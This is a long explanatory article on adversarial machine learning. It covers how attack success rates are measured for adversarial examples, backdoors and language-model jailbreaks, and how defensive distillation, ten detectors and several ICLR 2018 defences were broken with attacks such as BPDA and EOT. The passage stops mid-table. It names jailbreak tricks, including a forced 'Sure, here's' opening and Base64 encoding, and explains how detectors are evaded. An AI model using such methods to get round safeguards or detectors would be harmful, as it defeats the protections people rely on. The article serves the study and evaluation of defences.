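# How adversarial machine learning measures success, and why many of its reported gains were reversed

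## Three kinds of attack and how each defines success

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to build systems that resist them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Much of that work concerns three kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a trained model make a mistake. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, usually during training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards should have blocked.

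Researchers in all three fields report an attack success rate (ASR), but its numerator and denominator differ from field to field, and often between papers in the same field.

### Adversarial examples

The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

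The noise is not random. Training a classifier means reducing a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of that loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the answer worse. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

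Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. No single pixel changes visibly, but the effects of many small changes on the output add up.

That ε is the perturbation limit, the largest change the attacker may make, and it means something only together with a distance measure. Under the most common one, written ℓ∞, ε caps the change to any single pixel. Under ℓ2 it caps the length of the whole change, taken as one long vector. The standard score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of N test images that the model f classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit:

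$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Clean accuracy is the same share with no alteration at all.

Whether attack success and robust accuracy add up to 100% depends on how a paper treats images the model misclassifies before any attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) excludes these images when the attacker wants any error at all. Its success rate is then the share of initially correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. When the attacker wants one particular wrong label, its formula divides by all images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) uses all images throughout and treats the result as robust accuracy from the attacker's point of view.

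Take a model with 95% clean accuracy and 47% robust accuracy. Over all images, the attack success rate is 53%. Over the images first classified correctly, it is (95 − 47) / 95, or 50.5%. (Someone who counts only the newly broken images but divides by all of them gets 48%.) A gap of 2.5 points looks harmless, but it grows as clean accuracy falls, and it can turn a ranking around. Model B here is an invented competitor with lower clean accuracy:

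| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR, all images | ASR, images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 47% | 53% | 50.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 45% | 55% | 43.8% |

Model A is more robust by one measure and less robust by the other, even though both are calculated correctly. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers attack success because robust accuracy combines a model's resistance to attack with its accuracy on unattacked inputs. The two scores add up to one only when this clean accuracy is 100%, as the paper notes.

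Researchers also disagree about what counts as an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention in a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers require the model to have classified the original input correctly, while others accept any altered input whose label differs from the original's. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial examples", wrote that the community had no standard definition of it.

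In some papers, the attack searches for the smallest alteration that fools the model on each image, with no fixed ε. These papers report the average or median size of the alterations, so a larger number means a more robust model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still listed the split between success at a fixed limit and median perturbation size among the obstacles to comparing attacks. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that, even with a fixed limit, which of two defences was more robust could change with the choice of ε or the number of steps the attack took. They recommended plotting the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

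### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes earlier, during training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model or downloads a ready-made one. They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of some training images from a data set of US traffic signs, and changed the labels on those copies. A model trained on the mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered images. The team then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

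The yellow square is the trigger. Backdoor papers normally report both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The second figure is uninformative without the first, since a model that labels every image "speed limit" would score 100% on it when that is the target class. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer tests the delivered model on their own images and rejects it if accuracy is too low, so a model whose backdoor ruins clean accuracy would not be deployed.

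Write T(x) for the input x with the trigger added and t for the target class. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, define the rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y): y \ne t \text{ and } f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{(x,y): y \ne t\}}$$

The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has no such condition and covers the whole test set.

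Suppose there are ten classes with equally many images each, and a clean model that is always right and ignores the trigger. The model correctly assigns a tenth of the images to class t, so the survey's formula gives it a backdoor success rate of 10%, while Riaz and Yu's gives it 0%. The difference is smaller for a working backdoor. If the trigger moves half of the other images into class t and the target-class images stay there, the two formulas give 55% and 50%. The choice of formula therefore matters most at low success rates, when a defender wants to say that a backdoor is gone.

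A looser kind of backdoor only has to make the model wrong. Gu and colleagues trained one to give triggered signs a random incorrect label, and the model's accuracy on them fell to 1.3%, a failure rate of nearly 99%. That does not make it a stronger attack than the one that scored 90.3%, because any error counted as a success here, and a model without the backdoor already got 18% of the signs with the yellow square wrong. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which reruns many attacks and defences in one code base, attributes the field's unfair comparisons mainly to differences in set-up and work that is hard to reproduce.

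### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak tries to make a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, such as one for help creating a phishing website, a fake page that steals passwords. The attacker can add an instruction to the end of the request telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". A model that begins this way may go on to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes this suffix among its examples of jailbreaks. Other jailbreaks rewrite the request in an encoding such as Base64 or change the model's settings.

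A line of code can check whether an image classifier's answer is right. A language model asked about phishing may refuse, partly comply, or comply with useless advice, so someone or something has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Researchers call this the judge, and it can be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "harmful" has no formal definition, so the judge's errors directly affect the score.

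The usual set-up has n harmful requests and collects K responses to each, perhaps from K different jailbreak prompts, perhaps from one prompt sent K times. With J equal to 1 when the judge accepts a response as a success and 0 when it does not, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k=1,\dots,K} J(R_{i,k};P_i)$$

where P_i is the i-th request and R_{i,k} the k-th response to it. The maximum means that one accepted response is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the name misleads here, because the fraction counts goals that the attacker reached and not attacks that worked. With K = 1 the formula gives the one-shot rate; with a larger K it gives a best-of-K rate, which can only stay level or rise as K grows.

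Suppose a tester collects ten responses to each of 100 requests, 1,000 in all, and the judge accepts 30 of them, spread over 10 of the requests. The attack's success rate is then 3% if measured per response and 10% if measured per request.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

These scores mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence because, they argue, an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. "This model is robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. But another laboratory can test the claim that "this model keeps 47% accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255".

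An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the specific answer the attacker chose, which is harder. Sometimes one kind of error matters more than another. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model's internals and compute gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and look at outputs. Some black-box attackers see the model's probabilities for every class, while others see only its final label. Some cannot query the target at all, so they build their attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Real attackers often have little access. Researchers still test with white-box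 attacks because they want to know the worst case, and because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but not to hide the design of the defence.

The three fields differ most in what they allow the attacker to do. In adversarial examples, the attacker may make only a small change to an input. A backdoor attacker must influence both training and the later input, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues found in no other kind of attack. A jailbreak attacker can usually write any prompt. The limit on changes makes sense for images because a picture of a cat that is changed into a picture of a dog should get a new label. Instructions for a phishing site are unwelcome whatever prompt produced them,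 so a jailbreak has no natural original prompt that the attacker must stay close to.

Papers omit parts of the threat model or enforce different parts. *Back in Black* (2021) compares two untargeted black-box attacks on the same ImageNet classifier, with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. Before preferring the second, a reader has to know whether each paper counted any wrong label as a success, or only a wrong label achieved within a set number of queries and within a set distance of the original image.

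### Why one success outweighs many failures

A claim of robustness covers every input that the threat model permits. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set, each image is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. Even if the attacker could only raise each number by ε, lower it by ε or leave it alone, one photograph would have 3 to the power 3,072 variants, a figure with more than 1,400 digits. No one can check them all, so an attack is a search that tries a few promising candidates.

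If the search finds an altered image within the limit that the model misclassifies, the matter is closed for that image. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been poor. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound:

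$$\mathrm{RA}_{true} \le \mathrm{RA}_{measured}$$

A model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true accuracy under attack, because a better attack can lower the measured value. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks, and they published their code and invited others to lower the figure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that *no* attack works.

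Random testing helps little against an attacker, who does not pick inputs at random. In an example from the same paper, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A search for adversarial examples can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a classifier that gives an image 99.9% for "airplane" and 0.1% for "cat". A small change to a pixel shifts those percentages slightly, so the attacker can see which way to push. If the classifier instead outputs only its top label, "airplane", small changes no longer affect the output. Attacks that depend on the gradient then fail, and measured robust accuracy rises sharply, but the model still misclassifies every altered image it misclassified before. This is called gradient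 masking, and a defence can produce it without its designers intending to. An attacker can often get around it by training a second model that does have gradients, building adversarial examples on that model, and using them on the first.

The asymmetry has limits. An attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that fools it with a larger change is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. A defence may also keep some value after a successful attack. If its robust accuracy falls from 60% to 47%, it is weaker than advertised but still better than nothing. And for some models, mathematicians can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy that will hold against any later attack within the threat model. But such proofs cover particular test images and a particular ε, and in 2019 the best of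 them certified far less robustness than unproved defences appeared to have. Vassilev and colleagues describe many of the field's mitigations as empirical, adopted because they seem to work.

Backdoors place a similar burden on the defender. Riaz and Yu describe an attacker who keeps a private copy of the model and tries variants of a triggered input until one works, while the defender has to judge the model from a limited sample. Jailbreak defenders are worse off still, because prompts have no limit and the space they would have to search is therefore unbounded. A single jailbreak refutes the claim that a model *never* complies, but to refute a claim that it complies with 3% of requests, a critic has to measure the same quantity.

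### Incommensurable scores

Two scores are incommensurable when they measure different things and so can't be meaningfully ranked. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a trial that reports the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug and after three years on the old one. Both figures could be accurate and still not show which drug was better. The two rates have different estimands, the statistical term for the underlying quantities they are meant to estimate. A larger sample would make each estimate more precise but would not make the two comparable.

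A reader who knows a model's clean accuracy can convert a rate of 53% of all images into 50.5% of those first classified correctly. Converting the jailbreak figures requires a record of which responses belonged to which request. With ten responses to each of 100 requests, 30 accepted responses could come from as few as 3 requests or as many as 30, so a rate of 3% per response fits any rate per request from 3% to 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

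## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2015 to 2017

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences against adversarial examples to show near-total protection in its inventors' tests. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. By the following summer, another team had raised the rate to above 96%.

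### How defensive distillation works

Just before its final step, a classifier has one score for each class, called a logit. The final step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing the order of the classes. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100.

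Distillation began as a way to compress models: a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one produces. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for security instead:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
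3. Train a second network on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

They expected the softer labels to discourage overconfidence and make the model smoother, so that its output would change little when the input changed. Attacks that follow gradients would then have little to guide them. On CIFAR-10, distillation shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10<sup>30</sup>.

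Their test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount and was limited here to 112 pixels. They tried to make each model assign 100 images to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per model. On MNIST, the attack succeeded in 91% of attempts at a training temperature of 1, 24.67% at 5 and 0.45% at 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced its success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack behind the panda example. With ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, that attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

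Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better. But they didn't expect an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model, and it was "not clear" to them how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

### Why the attacks failed, and how they recovered

Returning to T = 1 after training stopped the attacks. During training the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger, and they stay that large after deployment, when nothing divides them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the average combined size of the logits as 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. If logits grow 100 times larger, a gap of 5 between two of them becomes a gap of 500, and the probability of the lower-scoring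 class drops from 0.7% to about 10<sup>-217</sup>. A 32-bit number can't hold a value that small, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

This is a very pure form of gradient masking. Changing the temperature of a trained network does not reorder its logits, so the network gives every image, adversarial or not, the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the old attack. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and made two smaller changes to how JSMA picks pixels. The repaired attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images on a distilled MNIST network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it reached 86% and needed 45 pixels. (They called this comparison not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.)

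A month later they published a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z is the logits and t is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target, and it reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others. The attack searches over values of c to find a good balance between the two terms.

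The important choice is to compute f from logits rather than probabilities. Probabilities barely change near the original image and then change very fast, so no single value of c suits the whole search. Even on an MNIST network with no defence, attacks using some probability-based versions of f reached the hardest target class for fewer than one image in five, while the attack using the logit version reached it for every image.

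The new attack succeeded against distilled networks on 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images under each of three distance measures. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the temperature experiment, JSMA's success again fell as the temperature rose, but the average size of the changes the new attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had weakened JSMA without making the model more robust. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why fast gradient sign still failed after the same division by T.

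Attacks that don't use the distilled model's gradients support the same conclusion. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an undefended network, using a parameter κ to set the margin by which that network had to misclassify them. At κ = 40 these examples fooled the distilled network nearly every time, though κ = 20 was enough between two undefended networks. Papernot, McDaniel and four co-authors evaded their own defence using a substitute model in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016).

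The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) uses only the model's final label. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only steps after which the model is still wrong. Converted to ordinary distances, the paper's figures imply that distillation raised the median change needed to fool the model by about 8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's averages for randomly chosen targets also rose, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. So distillation probably had some real effect on CIFAR-10, from a very low base, but far less than the first tests suggested.

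Two of the inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), writing that the defence "can now be evaded". They blamed gradient masking and the ease with which adversarial examples transfer between models. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" class for inputs on which the first network is uncertain. To check for masking, they tested it with substitute models as well as direct attacks. It handled a large share of small alterations on MNIST and lowered clean accuracy by about one point, but one optimisation attack still succeeded under some conditions. They called the evaluation preliminary.

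### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of labelling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such schemes from the first seven papers on the idea. Many looked excellent against simple attacks. Rebuilt versions of the first two schemes in the table below caught nearly 100% of examples from fast gradient sign and JSMA, the third caught 99%, and the dropout detector caught 96%. The original tests of the blur defence used fast gradient sign. The detector that examines principal components of inner layers had caught 80% of examples from an early optimisation attack with no false alarms.

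Carlini and Wagner then ran their own attack, first with no knowledge of the detector and then with full knowledge. Distances in the table are average ℓ2 changes, and the baseline on an undefended MNIST network is 2.05.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | An eleventh class, trained on adversarial images | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | 100% success, distance 2.26 |
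| Separate network | Differences between natural and altered images | Catches 98% on MNIST | 100% success, distance 2.31 |
| Inner-layer network | Signs of attack inside the classifier | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Unusual activity in the minor components | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by leaving those components alone |
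| Reduced image | Nothing; the classifier sees only the main components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Unusual patterns inside the classifier | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Two-sample test | Whether a whole batch of images looks natural | Fails on both data sets | Not needed |
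| Density estimate | Distance from training images of the same class, in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST at distance 3.81 |
| Dropout | Disagreement between runs with random parts of the network switched off | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blur | Nothing; averages neighbouring pixels first | Stops 80% of weak examples | No increase in distance |

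The principal-component detector relied on the black border around MNIST digits. Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along them. In MNIST, the last patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels that never vary. A typical attack changes those pixels slightly, which makes it detectable. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference between original and attacked images disappeared.

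An attacker who knows the detector must fool both it and the classifier with the same input. To attack the detector built as a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with eleven classes, which returns the eleventh class whenever the detector flags the input. They then ran their usual attack on this function, targeting one of the other ten classes.

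The same method failed against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. Other researchers might have stopped there and reported a partly successful defence. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's uncertainty score, which is computed from probabilities and so reintroduced the earlier scaling problem. They replaced the merged function with an average of the logit loss over several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and the attack's success rate rose to 98%.

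Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Evading the density estimate on MNIST took changes that made the digits begin to look suspicious to people. On CIFAR-10 the density estimate was useless, because 80% of the time the adversarial image scored as more typical of its class than the original did.

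Hiding a detector's parameters added little protection. An attacker who trained their own copy of the extra-class model on different data fooled the original 98% of the time. The changes were only 4% larger than the same attack needed against an undefended model.

### Smallest change and success at a fixed limit

The 0.45% and 100% success rates reported for attacks on distillation use different definitions of success. Papernot and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 112 pixels, while Carlini and Wagner counted it "no matter how much change was required". Attacks on undefended networks also succeed 100% of the time under the second definition, so the useful figure is the size of the change. On distilled MNIST networks, Carlini and Wagner's pixel-count attack needed to change an average of 19 pixels for a random target and 36 for the hardest one. Both averages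 are far below 112, so the defence also fails by Papernot and colleagues' measure.

Let d<sub>i</sub> be the smallest change that fools a model on image i. The attack success rate at a limit ε, over all N images, is then the share with d<sub>i</sub> ≤ ε, and the average of the d<sub>i</sub> follows from robust accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i = \int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

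The average smallest change is the whole area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, while a fixed-limit score reads off one point on it. Two curves can cross, and then the measures disagree. Here are two invented defences, each tested on five images:

| | Smallest change for each image | Mean | Median | ASR at ε = 1 | ASR at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.4, 0.8, 2.2, 3.0, 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 40% | 40% |
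| Defence B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0% | 100% |

Defence A is better by mean and by median. At a limit of 1, Defence B is better because no attack succeeds against it, but at a limit of 2, A is better again. Someone who needs a guarantee against changes of up to 1 should choose B, even though A has the better mean and median.

For example, the dropout detector increased the average change on CIFAR-10 fivefold, but only to 1.1. A test with a limit well below 1.1 would probably have shown a large gain, and one with a limit well above it almost none.

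Smallest-change scores can also mislead. Researchers often average only over the images on which the attack succeeded, and a weak attack succeeds on the easy ones. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions, one poor version solved 18% of the images for the hardest target class, while the logit version solved all of them. Yet the poor version looked better because its average distance was less than half as large, at 2.93 against 6.03.

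A failed search can also be mistaken for evidence that a large change is required. Papernot and colleagues reported the average smallest change needed to fool the network, which rose on MNIST from 1.55% of pixels to about 14% with distillation. Their attack stopped after changing 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the second average may mostly reflect that limit.

### What Carlini and Wagner recommended

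After first breaking defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner asked designers to find out why an attack fails on a new defence, since the reason may be superficial. In their second paper, they also asked designers to attack the defended model directly with a powerful method and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples built on an undefended model do not transfer to it.

After testing the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them. Designers should test against a strong iterative attack, not just fast gradient sign or JSMA. They should also show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails. Detection papers should report the false-alarm rate with the detection rate, ideally including the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because an accuracy of 60% alone could describe a useful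 detector or a worthless one. Researchers should support results on MNIST with tests on a harder data set. They should also release their code. No code was public for seven of the ten detectors, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, so they had to rebuild those defences before testing them.

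## Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018

Designers soon began testing their defences against strong iterative attacks, as Carlini and Wagner had recommended, and new defences seemed to survive them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine of these defences. Seven relied on making gradients unusable, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

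### Which papers they chose

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main machine-learning conferences. Athalye and colleagues selected the papers accepted for ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed security only against black-box attackers. They included a paper on detecting adversarial examples, although its authors had not proposed their method as a defence.

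The study tested a whole class of papers rather than picking out weak ones, so seven out of nine is a rough failure rate for the unproved white-box defences that passed peer review at ICLR 2018.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design, rather than by the network learning misleading gradients during training. They identified three kinds and developed an attack technique for each.

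### Shattered gradients and a differentiable stand-in

A gradient is shattered when it is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow, is an example. It replaces each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with a list of l zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

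With ten levels, pixel values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. But moving a pixel from 0.69 to 0.71 does change the code, so an attacker can still influence the model.

Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying derivatives on the way. In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker keeps the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a similar, smoother function on the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp:

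$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

Many other defences first clean the image with some function g and then pass it to an ordinary classifier f. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to alter the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. Keeping the real defence on the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, described below.

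A model using thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attack designed for it in the original paper, at a perturbation limit of ε = 0.031 (8/256). BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that limit and to 0% at the full limit.

### Stochastic gradients and averaging

Some defences are random, so a gradient computed on one run may not help an attacker on the next. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gave 12,528 possible patterns. Their strongest attack optimised one altered image against 21 fixed patterns at once. They called an attack on all the patterns "computationally impossible".

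An attacker can instead draw a few new patterns at every step and average their gradients. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker doesn't have to list all the patterns. The strongest attack in the original tests had left Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to 0.0%, even though an altered image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier in ten runs out of ten.

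Athalye and colleagues also rejected the argument that a defence is more robust if adversarial examples for it take longer to find, for example ten seconds instead of one.

### Vanishing gradients and a change of variable

The third kind comes from long chains of computation. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that estimates how probable an image is, given the training images. The defence goes through the image value by value, changes each to the most probable one within a set range, and then classifies the result. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a CIFAR-10 image requires a chain of 3,072 choices. The gradient through the whole chain is a product of very many derivatives, which easily shrinks towards zero (vanishes) or grows out of control (explodes).

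Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images and returned them unchanged, because the gradients had vanished. The researchers took this as evidence that adversarial examples for PixelDefend were hard to find, and they invited others to look for some.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, had a similar idea. They trained a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Given an image x, their defence looks for the z that minimises

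$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and classifies G(z) in place of x. The search is itself a loop of gradient descent steps, repeated from several random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues expected this loop to make gradient-based attacks difficult.

The remedy is to search only among images that the defence would leave alone. Let g be the defence, and choose a differentiable function h with

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \text{ for all } z$$

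Then f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), and the attacker no longer needs the derivative of g. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator, and the attacker minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The gradient now passes through G only once.

This attack would always succeed against a version of Defense-GAN that found the best z every time. The average change needed was 0.0027 in normalised ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. But the real search is imprecise and shifts even images that came from G, which was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore comes partly from its imprecise search. BPDA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%.

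### Original claims and new measurements

The other papers in the table below are:

- **Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).** Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours inside the network to recognise adversarial examples.
- **Input transformations.** Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of cleaning images. One is quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of unaltered photographs.
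- **Stochastic activation pruning (SAP).** Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switched off neurons at random during classification, mostly those with weak signals.
- **Adversarial training.** Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made afresh throughout training. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay's cascade version took some of its examples from an earlier network.

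| Defence | Data set and limit in the new test | Original claim | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding* | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| LID | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Beats earlier detectors on five attacks | 5% |
| Input transformations* | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | Up to about 50%, at a limit about six times larger | 0% |
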